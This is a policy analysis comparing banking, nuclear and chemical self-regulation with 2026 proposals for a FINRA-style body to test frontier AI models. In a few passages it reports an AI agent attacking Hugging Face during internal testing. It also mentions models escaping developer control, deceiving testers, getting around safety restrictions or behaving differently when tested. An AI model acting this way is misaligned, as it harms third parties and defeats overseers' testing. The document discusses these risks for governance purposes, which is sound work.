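The central banks of the main industrial countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, disrupted cross-border payments. The committee now has 45 member institutions, mostly central banks and bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, but members agree on standards by consensus and commit to applying them at home.

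The standards mainly concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its assets, with each asset weighted by risk. A bank with $100 billion in loans at a risk weight of 50% has $50 billion in risk-weighted assets, so a 7% requirement means it needs $3.5 billion in capital. If its government lowers the weight to 35%, the bank needs only $2.45 billion, although the loans are no safer. Small changes to national rules can therefore undo much of an international standard.

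Large banks could also lower their requirements by calculating risk weights with their own models. The final part of Basel III, the standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, limits this. Under the version agreed in December 2017, a bank's models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a 7% capital requirement, the capital it needs rises from $4.2 billion to just under $5.1 billion.

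Each jurisdiction turns the Basel standards into law in its own way. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies publish proposed rules, take comments and vote on a final version. The EU passes legislation, so member governments and the European Parliament can change the text. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, writes most of the rules.

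Since 2012 the Basel Committee has checked whether members do what they agreed to. It reports regularly on who has adopted each standard, and teams of experts from other members compare national rules with the Basel text. They grade the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The assessments have had some effect. China and Switzerland, for example, amended their rules during theirs.

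The grades had less effect on the EU. In December 2014 the committee rated the EU's rules materially non-compliant overall, partly because the EU had exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks on derivatives they sold to ordinary companies. The EU kept that exemption when it adopted the final Basel III rules a decade later. No bank closed its accounts with European banks because of the grade, and investors did not pull out. In the earlier condition, p is close to one, since national capital rules are public and experts can read them, but L is close to zero.

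Basel standards have spread widely despite this, helped at first by the threat of losing access to markets. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard. Other countries had to consider that their banks might need to meet it to operate in New York and London. The committee had made less progress in years of discussion, but it agreed on the first Basel accord in 1988.

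### The long delay to Basel III

The same two countries later showed how large members can delay a standard. The committee first set January 2022 as the start date for the final Basel III rules, then moved it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The United States missed both dates. Its agencies did not publish their first proposal until July 2023, and it stalled after banks and others objected, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman outlines proposed bank capital rules* (2026).

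Banks objected to the 2023 proposal partly because it went beyond Basel. According to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, the proposal was widely criticised for demanding more capital than the international standard. It also covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a new version that was compulsory mainly for the largest and most international banks and kept closer to the Basel text (Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*).

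The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to publish the new proposals. Its staff estimated that they would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by 4.8% and smaller banks' by 7.8%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of bank supervision, expected the Basel rules alone to raise the largest banks' requirements slightly. But the agencies also proposed to cut an extra charge on banks whose failure could threaten the whole financial system, which would more than offset the rise. A country that adopts an international minimum can still weaken rules that exceed it, as the United States could here because its version of the charge had been stricter than Basel required.

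The March proposals had no starting date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) warned in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without a date, banks' risk departments would struggle to get the resources to prepare. On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve the final rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). That would be almost four years after the committee's extended deadline.

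The American delay led to delays in Europe. The EU applied most of the final rules from January 2025, but it twice postponed the part on banks' trading risks to spare European banks costs that their American rivals avoided. Britain postponed its whole package in January 2025, and its regulator cited uncertainty about what the United States would do. Later that year the regulator proposed giving banks another year before the rules on their own trading-risk models applied. The table shows the status of the rules in each jurisdiction.

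| Jurisdiction | Start of most of the final rules | Start of the trading-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee's extended deadline | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| EU | January 2025 | January 2027 |
| Britain | January 2027 | January 2027, or January 2028 for banks' own models |
| United States | No final rule by 1 December 2026 | No final rule by 1 December 2026 |

Britain and the EU had reason to think moving first would hurt their banks. Trading in shares, bonds and derivatives can shift between London, Frankfurt and New York fairly easily, so a bank with higher capital costs may lose business to one with lower costs. AI developers raise the same objection to testing rules that their rivals don't have to follow. The Basel Committee could publish each member's progress, but it could not promise any member that the others would keep up.

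The standard still had some influence despite the delays. The EU and Britain postponed parts of it without abandoning it, and critics of the first American plan used the Basel text to argue that the plan was too strict. The slow pace of change in banking also helped the committee, and the earlier Basel III rules were already in force while members argued about the last ones.

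## Nuclear and chemical industry bodies: peer review with and without sanctions

FATF and the Basel Committee send experts from some countries to assess others. Nuclear power companies similarly assess one another's plants, through an American body set up in 1979 and an international one set up ten years later. The American chemical industry also set up a safety programme after a disaster, but let each company assess itself for the first decade. None of the three bodies has a public supervisor, so they offer evidence on when pressure from other firms is enough to change a company's behaviour.

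### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors feared that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and within the year founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a not-for-profit company in Atlanta. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, and it now has 22 members. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026.

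Chief executives of the member companies sit on INPO's board. Dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each company runs, supply most of INPO's annual budget of about $110 million. INPO has about 305 permanent staff. Many of the people who inspect a plant work at another one, because members also lend INPO employees. These loans usually last 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

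INPO and its members write standards that go beyond federal law. INPO also analyses accidents and equipment failures and reports the lessons to all plants, which must act on the recommendations in its two most serious grades of report. Every four years, a team of roughly 18 to 25 experts examines each plant on subjects from maintenance to radiation protection and watches its operators handle simulated emergencies. A smaller team visits halfway through the cycle. Members also send INPO monthly operating data, which its staff search for early signs of decline.

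INPO scores each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and briefs the company's chief executive. Weaker plants get more visits and sometimes a recovery plan. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said that just under 70% of plants were in the category that needs least attention (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). INPO wants 90% in that category by 2030.

### What a weak plant has to fear

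The scores are confidential, but other chief executives hear about weak plants. They meet several times a year and must attend a meeting to discuss INPO's evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

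If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive and then with the member's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It seems never to have done so, since every operator has been a member continuously.

Suspension from INPO would be costly because of insurance. Members have instructed INPO to give its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the industry owns collectively, and the results affect members' premiums. Although membership is legally voluntary, Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and has little respect for the NRC, says an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

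Insurance also gives each company a financial interest in the safety of the others. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a severe accident at any one of them once the damage exceeds the first layer of insurance. Devanney argues that the industry fully understood this only after Three Mile Island.

In the earlier condition for compliance, C < p × L, regular inspections raise p and the threat to insurance raises L. The cost of obeying, C, is also unusually low, because safer plants tend to be more profitable. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A $15 million maintenance programme that prevents two such shutdowns therefore saves the company $5 million, even if nobody enforces it. Camacho also cites 1998 research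 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. AI developers have less financial reason to obey, because a safety test that delays a model's release costs them sales.

INPO has the backing of the NRC, which can fine a company or close its plant. INPO keeps its evaluations private, but it must ensure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the company fails to report.

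### Peach Bottom

The best-known account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees considers self-regulation in the nuclear industry a surprising success. His title refers to how each company's future depends on how safely the others run their plants. The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a test case for how much power that dependence gives companies over one another.

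INPO found the problems at Peach Bottom early. In December 1984 its evaluators reported "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. A year later they listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the company's chairman that nothing would improve until he personally acknowledged the need for change (Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology*).

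The NRC had no more success at first. According to the NRC, it fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for violations that followed errors by four licensed operators, and a senior official wrote to the chairman about the staff's complacency. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the company to shut down both reactors because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, as its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that NRC investigators had confirmed reports of operators sleeping on the job, playing video games and holding rubber-band fights.

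INPO returned in October 1987 and found that the company had done little to hold its senior managers accountable (Three Mile Island Alert). On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote again, this time describing the history of INPO's evaluations and what he called serious performance problems. The company's president, John Austin (1988), sent a copy of the letter to the NRC and wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned in February.

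Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom for more than two years, even though INPO had identified the problem and Pate had taken it to the top of the company. The NRC's fine was also too small to work. Peach Bottom could generate about 2,000 megawatts, so if replacement electricity cost $30 a megawatt-hour, a shutdown would cost the company about $60,000 an hour. The fine was less than the cost of four hours of shutdown, and the actual shutdown lasted well over a year. Pate's second letter may have helped to force out the president, but by then the company needed to convince the NRC that it had changed.

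### Has INPO made reactors safer?

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since 1979. INPO reports that the median plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest recorded levels. Emergency shutdowns were at record lows for two years, then rose in late 2023 and early 2024.

INPO's contribution to this improvement is hard to measure. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, engineers learned more about the reactors, and owners had good commercial reasons to keep them running. Place himself gives most of the credit to the companies and some to other industry bodies.

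The absence of another serious accident is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said the agency put the chance of a severe accident within 20 years at about 50%, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Even if the risk had stayed that high, there would have been a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of no severe accident in 40 years. Falling rates of shutdowns and equipment failures are better evidence because these events are much more common, but the rates cannot show who was responsible for the improvement.

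Much of the evidence also comes from INPO. In its January 2025 chapter for the NRC's report, INPO said that its aim of halving the number of consequential events, which it regards as warnings of something worse, was "proving to be challenging". A year later, Place said the industry had beaten its annual targets for these events every year. Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't easily check because INPO keeps the plant-by-plant data on a website for members.

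POGO complained in 1996 that the NRC had left the industry to regulate itself, and that worry is current again. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. This reasoning is risky if companies listen to INPO partly because the NRC might act. INPO also has to attract newcomers, because an accident at one of their plants would hurt its existing members too. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers, though another hoped to join. Some newcomers doubt that methods developed for large reactors suit small ones.

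### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 led nuclear companies to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. WANO copied INPO's peer reviews and exchange of reports on accidents and faults. Its members now run more than 400 reactors. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, which covers the United States and plants in countries including Canada, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

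WANO could not copy the institutions around INPO. No world regulator can close a reactor after a bad review, so the consequences depend on each country's authorities. WANO's members also have no common insurer comparable to NEIL. The foreign members of INPO's regional centre follow its rules for dealing with weak plants only voluntarily.

WANO's reviews were also weaker and less frequent. Before 2011, each plant had a compulsory review only once every six years. The company that ran Fukushima Daiichi in Japan belonged to WANO when a tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. As WANO's founders had feared, the damage to the industry spread far beyond Japan. Germany closed its nuclear plants, and plans for new American ones stalled.

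A commission of 14 senior executives proposed reforms, and WANO's members approved them unanimously that October (World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*). WANO now reviews plants every four years, with a follow-up visit after two. It also reviews companies' head offices and, according to EPRI Journal (2017), gives chief executives a confidential numerical score for each plant it reviews. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reports that WANO more recently began collecting about 60 performance indicators from every reactor each quarter, such as whether maintenance is falling behind. These changes brought WANO's methods much closer to INPO's.

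The reforms did less about plant design, although Fukushima's sea defences were a design failure. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) reported that reviews would extend to design upgrades. Nuclear Engineering International reported that WANO found this difficult. By 2018 its reviewers looked at general design information, but WANO still did not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Acting on a review of a sea wall's height might have required expensive construction, whereas advice about training and procedures usually costs much less to follow.

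Kearney also reported that members had agreed to sanctions for non-compliance. As a private association, WANO can threaten a company's membership and its standing with other operators, but it needs a government or an insurer to impose a larger loss. Politics also limits cooperation. American export controls have reduced what INPO can share with WANO, and Place says that several companies moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

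### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Canada's chemical industry had already introduced a version, and by 2000 the industry had adopted other versions in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

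Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what a company had to manage but set no targets. For example, they required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently disregarded the programme, but it expelled none for this in the first decade.

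King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants.

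A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity. Their weights came from the size of spill that requires an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10,000 pounds of the alcohol would therefore get the same score as one that released two pounds of arsenic. They then calculated, for each plant and year,

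relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

A positive figure meant a plant polluted more than similar plants. King and Lenox averaged the figures across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked the averages from year to year.

Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than their peers. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The chemical industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. The pace of improvement increased after 1990, but only among non-members.

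King and Lenox's study is strong evidence that the programme did little to cut members' emissions, but weaker evidence that it made them worse. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method removes permanent differences between companies, but it relies on the few that joined or left the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their emissions look higher at the start. The study also did not measure accidents, which were the reason for the programme.

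King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have improved more on other parts of the codes, and suggested that later research examine worker accidents and unexpected releases. Companies had more reason of their own to take the programme's advice on accidents than on emissions, because an explosion is public and immediately costs a company money, while few people notice slightly higher emissions. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on King and Lenox's study and two later studies of Responsible Care to discuss how such programmes can attract poor performers and companies that leave the effort to others.

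The industry did tighten the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Terry Yosie, an industry official, answered new criticism from Lenox by pointing to a modernised management system and compulsory security rules with outside verification. American members later also had to have independent auditors certify their management systems. King wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, before outside verification began, so they cannot show whether verification worked. An auditor who certifies a management system checks that the company has a plan to reduce pollution, which is easier than checking that pollution has fallen.

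### When peer pressure works

A common explanation for INPO's success is that an accident at one member harms all the others, the members are few enough to monitor, and someone can penalise a company that ignores the other members. The three bodies compare as follows.

| | INPO | WANO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one accident harm all? | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly through reputation |
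| Number of members | 22 | Operators of more than 400 reactors | About 180 companies |
| Who checks? | INPO staff and peers | Peers from other companies | Each company checks itself |
| Who can impose a serious loss? | The NRC and the industry's insurer | National authorities, to varying degrees | The association, by expulsion, which it did not use |

A shared reputation was not enough to make every company do its part. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so every company had an interest in the others' behaviour. But the shared reputation also let a poor performer benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the work to others. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without changing how much its members pollute.

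The comparison can't separate the effects of small membership, outside checks and penalties, because INPO had all three and Responsible Care had none. King and Lenox mention another difference: regulation limited competition between nuclear companies. Competition has since grown in parts of the American electricity market, and INPO says its members still share safety information, so limited competition may matter less than it seems.

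Peach Bottom is better evidence that penalties matter, because the plant, the company and INPO's advice stayed much the same while the penalty changed. King and Lenox say INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, though, the shutdown came before Pate's second letter. Similarly, in the British pensions review, firms moved quickly only after the government began to publish their progress.

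There are no more leading AI developers than INPO members, and a disaster caused by one developer could bring restrictions on all of them. But the developers compete for the same customers, and the standards body that OpenAI and its rivals are planning would have no public supervisor to back it as the NRC backs INPO.

### Secrecy and candour

INPO's members must not pass its reports to outsiders and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that this confidentiality is essential because plant staff speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to use what they say privately and constructively. The argument is reasonable. If an operator admits to ignoring an alarm, INPO can warn every other plant, but the operator might stay silent if a newspaper or a court could obtain the report.

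Secrecy prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its score or pressing the company to improve. It also makes INPO's work hard to judge and weakens what Schmidt and Wood call throughput legitimacy, which requires an open process. In the chemical industry, King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weakness only because federal law made plants publish their emissions. They recommend that "informed outsiders" check members and administer penalties.

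INPO keeps its reports from the public but sends them to the insurer and makes sure that the NRC hears about legal breaches. An AI body could do the same with the results of safety tests, some of which would be dangerous to publish because they describe how to misuse a model. It would need an insurer or regulator willing to act on the results, and a published measure of safety, comparable to chemical emissions data, so that outsiders could tell whether the private system was working.

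## American plans for a supervised AI self-regulator

When INPO's pressure on a plant failed, a federal regulator could step in. Several American plans from 2026 would give an AI industry body similar backing, with FINRA as the template. They differ on who must join, who pays and which agency supervises, and most include little detail on what happens to a developer that breaks the rules.

The plans gained support because the government had begun restricting models without a settled procedure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. The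 restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Thomas (2026) concluded in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that neither the developers nor the government thought this improvised approach was working.

### The four designs

Mark Thomas published the first design in April, while a law student at Harvard. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency that would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' voluntary body, as the SRO. Each member company would have a seat on the board.

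In July Thomas revised the plan. Members would now elect the industry governors, which would keep the board small and make it harder for one company to push rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. He also dropped the idea of a new agency, which could take years to set up, and proposed building the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

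In June, Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, modelled on FINRA. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026) describes a private body that could pay market salaries, hold classified information and check developers' safety practices before they release a model. Google hopes other countries would accept the FARO's approvals.

On 14 July Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a Standards Body that would test the models itself. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan. The administration had not published the plan, and Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with it. They said the new regulator would report to the SEC and that Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help to set safety standards.

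| | Thomas's July design | Google's FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body | Bessent's plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, until a capability test replaces this | The same threshold at first, then a capability test | Voluntary at first; covers labs whose models reach set benchmark scores | Blank |
| Board | Independent majority; members elect the industry governors | Independent and industry directors; proportions blank | Includes technical experts and open-source representatives; proportions blank | Blank, apart from a role for industry |
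| Funding | Levy on sellers of computing power; rate blank | Industry; method blank | Mostly industry; method blank | Blank |
| Supervisor | New agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency; choice left open | Federal oversight; agency blank | SEC; its exact role blank |
| Tests | Safety tests before use, plus audits of the developer | Yearly audits of procedures, later of the models themselves | Cyber, biological and other dangers, and signs of deception | Blank |
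| Penalties | Extra tests, closer monitoring, suspension and fines; amounts blank | Blank | Later, no US release without a pass; other penalties blank | Blank |

Thomas and Google would both start with a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market exceed it. The threshold is fairly easy to apply but is a poor guide to what a model can do, so both want to replace it.

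Hassabis would use benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, from the start. They could catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train, but someone has to run them before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and a developer might tune a model to score just below the threshold. The Standards Body would also choose its own benchmarks. Thomas would have the supervisor set the threshold, because the threshold determines which companies bear the costs and which get a vote. Thomas's arrangement is safer, since existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

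### A model in Hassabis's process

Under Hassabis's proposal, a lab becomes a Frontier Lab if a model it plans to release scores above the benchmark thresholds. The Standards Body would then encourage the lab to publish technical details of the model, protect its computer systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Hassabis expects the title to carry prestige, which is one of the few rewards for taking part at this stage.

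The lab can give the body access to the model up to 30 days before release, in this case from 30 January. Working with federal agencies and the national laboratories, the body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also looks for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions, and checks for good practices, such as keeping the model's reasoning readable to people. If the testers find that the model gives useful help in growing a dangerous virus, the lab can fix the problem before release. But because the process is voluntary, the lab can also release the model on 1 March as planned.

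Hassabis wants passing the tests to become a condition of release in the United States once they have proved effective. A lab whose model failed would have to fix it before selling it there. Labs would also have to work with the body on any critical weaknesses found after release. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were effective, what would count as a pass or how a lab could appeal.

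The move to a compulsory pass would make both p and L high in the earlier condition for compliance, C < p × L. A lab that skips a voluntary review risks only its reputation, whereas releasing a model without a compulsory pass would put its American sales at risk. The body would also almost certainly notice a public release. But p would still be low for a lab whose dangerous model passed because the tests missed the danger.

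FINRA offers little guidance on this part of the plan. It regulates brokers' conduct and, as The Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* notes, generally plays little part in vetting investment products before they go on sale. A compulsory pass for AI models would be closer to new drug approval.

The process would also miss models that a lab uses only internally. In July, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. The agent was using an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough, but he does not say how it would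 make a reluctant lab slow down.

### What Thomas adds

Thomas called enforcement the least developed part of the proposals and proposed much of the missing detail. One group of staff would design the tests, and another would enforce the rules and examine a developer's work from its choice of training data to its monitoring after release. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests.

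If the lab in the example released its model without a pass, the SRO's enforcement staff would first try to agree on a remedy with the lab. If the lab disputed the finding and the two sides could not settle, the SRO would hold a formal hearing. The lab could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

In April, Thomas wanted the SRO to be able to suspend a model, fine its developer or, in extreme cases, stop the developer from operating. By July he expected the SRO to impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor handled major violations that called for large fines or the suspension of a released model. The change makes the plan easier to defend in court, because a public agency would impose the harshest penalties. It also makes the SRO more dependent on a supervisor that may not want to act against a powerful company.

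Appeals could last longer than a model's commercial life. The SEC took 11 years to cut one broker's penalty, while AI developers often replace their leading models within months. Thomas sets no time limit on appeals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review, along with rules on whether a model can stay in use with extra safeguards in the meantime.

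Thomas also worries that an SRO would write enough rules to satisfy the law and then stop. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. The federal energy regulator can already make a similar demand of the SRO for the electricity grid, but it cannot impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules. Britain's SIB, whose strongest power over an SRO was too drastic to use, shows why a supervisor needs options like these.

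Thomas would fund the SRO by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $200 billion a year on this computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so half the money would hire 100 engineers and the rest could pay for testing. A levy would give any one developer less power over the budget than membership fees would, but it would not remove that power, because Google and some other developers also sell computing.

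His most original idea is to license the people in charge of safety at each developer. These safety officers would sign off on tests and could report problems directly to the SRO's board through a committee of their own. An officer who approved a false result could lose the licence and be unable to do the same job at another lab. FINRA bars far more people than firms, so this penalty may be easier to use than suspending a company.

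Compulsory membership and binding rules would need a statute. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust law. The government could then limit its AI purchases to developers that followed the new body's standards.

### Government agencies instead

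Other plans would give most of this work to the government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that this agency would have the power, from its first day, to block a model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark nevertheless called Hassabis's framework "excellent".

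The draft bill that Anthropic later gave to members of Congress is much more cautious about blocking models. According to Baker Botts, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

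No other federal agency could suspend a model under the bill. Anthropic has an interest in these limits after the export controls of June, but the limits also serve the public interest. A judge could ask for evidence before the government took a product off the market, and officials could not use a safety law to punish a company they disliked. The drawback is that a dangerous model might stay in use during the legal dispute.

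OpenAI proposes strengthening CAISI and requiring the most capable models to undergo CAISI's tests before public release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) says CAISI should recommend safeguards but not approve or block models. Developers would decide whether to release their models, but would have to publish the findings and their responses. CAISI would also certify independent assessors to check developers periodically, including their most capable internal models and their progress towards AI that speeds up its own development.

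The model that helps to grow a virus would fare differently under each plan. Amodei's agency could block it at once. Under Anthropic's bill, an evaluator might report it, and a judge could then stop it if the danger was near and severe enough. Under OpenAI's plan, the lab could still release it but would have to publish CAISI's findings. Publicity seems to have worked when the British Treasury named slow insurers, but publishing these findings would also alert people who wanted to misuse the model.

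OpenAI's plan has another weakness. CAISI would have a legal deadline for each test, and if it missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means Congress could make the tests meaningless by cutting CAISI's budget. Industry funding is meant to avoid this problem.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency every advantage of an SRO, including high salaries, industry funding and faster rule-making. But he argues that it never has, whereas it has repeatedly given them to SROs. Congress does sometimes relax the usual limits on agency hiring, and OpenAI points to the special hiring powers of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor programme. Congress would probably have to relax the limits much further for an agency to match the labs' pay. The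 case for a private body therefore depends heavily on what Congress is willing to pass.

### A dozen powerful members

Thomas relies mainly on the board's independent majority to stop a dozen powerful members from capturing the SRO. A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. With ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate.

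Thomas wants this double approval so that the whole industry respects the independent governors. But it would also let the labs reject anyone they expected to be strict. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint one the labs had rejected. It would be better to let the supervisor fill a seat that stayed empty for too long, although that would give politicians more influence over the board.

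Thomas also expects the members to police one another. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company should always want the SRO to enforce it. This is plausible for a rule that mainly burdens a company's rivals, but less so for one that every member dislikes. Nasdaq dealers in the early 1990s, for example, were competitors who shared an interest in weak enforcement.

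The largest labs could also use strict rules to keep newcomers out. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated approval process. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, so most start-ups would not be affected. A newcomer that reached the frontier would have more protection if the SRO reserved board seats for small firms, as FINRA does.

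### Tests that may not work

A compulsory test does little good if dangerous models can pass it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn that AI benchmarks quickly become too easy and that testers often leave out how uncertain their results are. That uncertainty can be large. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and the testers run it 300 times. The chance that they see nothing wrong is

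0.999^300 ≈ 0.74

so the model would pass about three times out of four. If customers then ran it a million times, it would behave dangerously about 1,000 times. The testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem even once. Real tests can do better by concentrating on situations where trouble is likely, but they can also do worse if the model behaves differently when it is under test.

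To address this problem, Hassabis would have the body replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. He would make a pass compulsory only after the tests had worked in practice. It would be hard to know when they had, since a year without a disaster could mean that the tests are good or that no dangerous model appeared.

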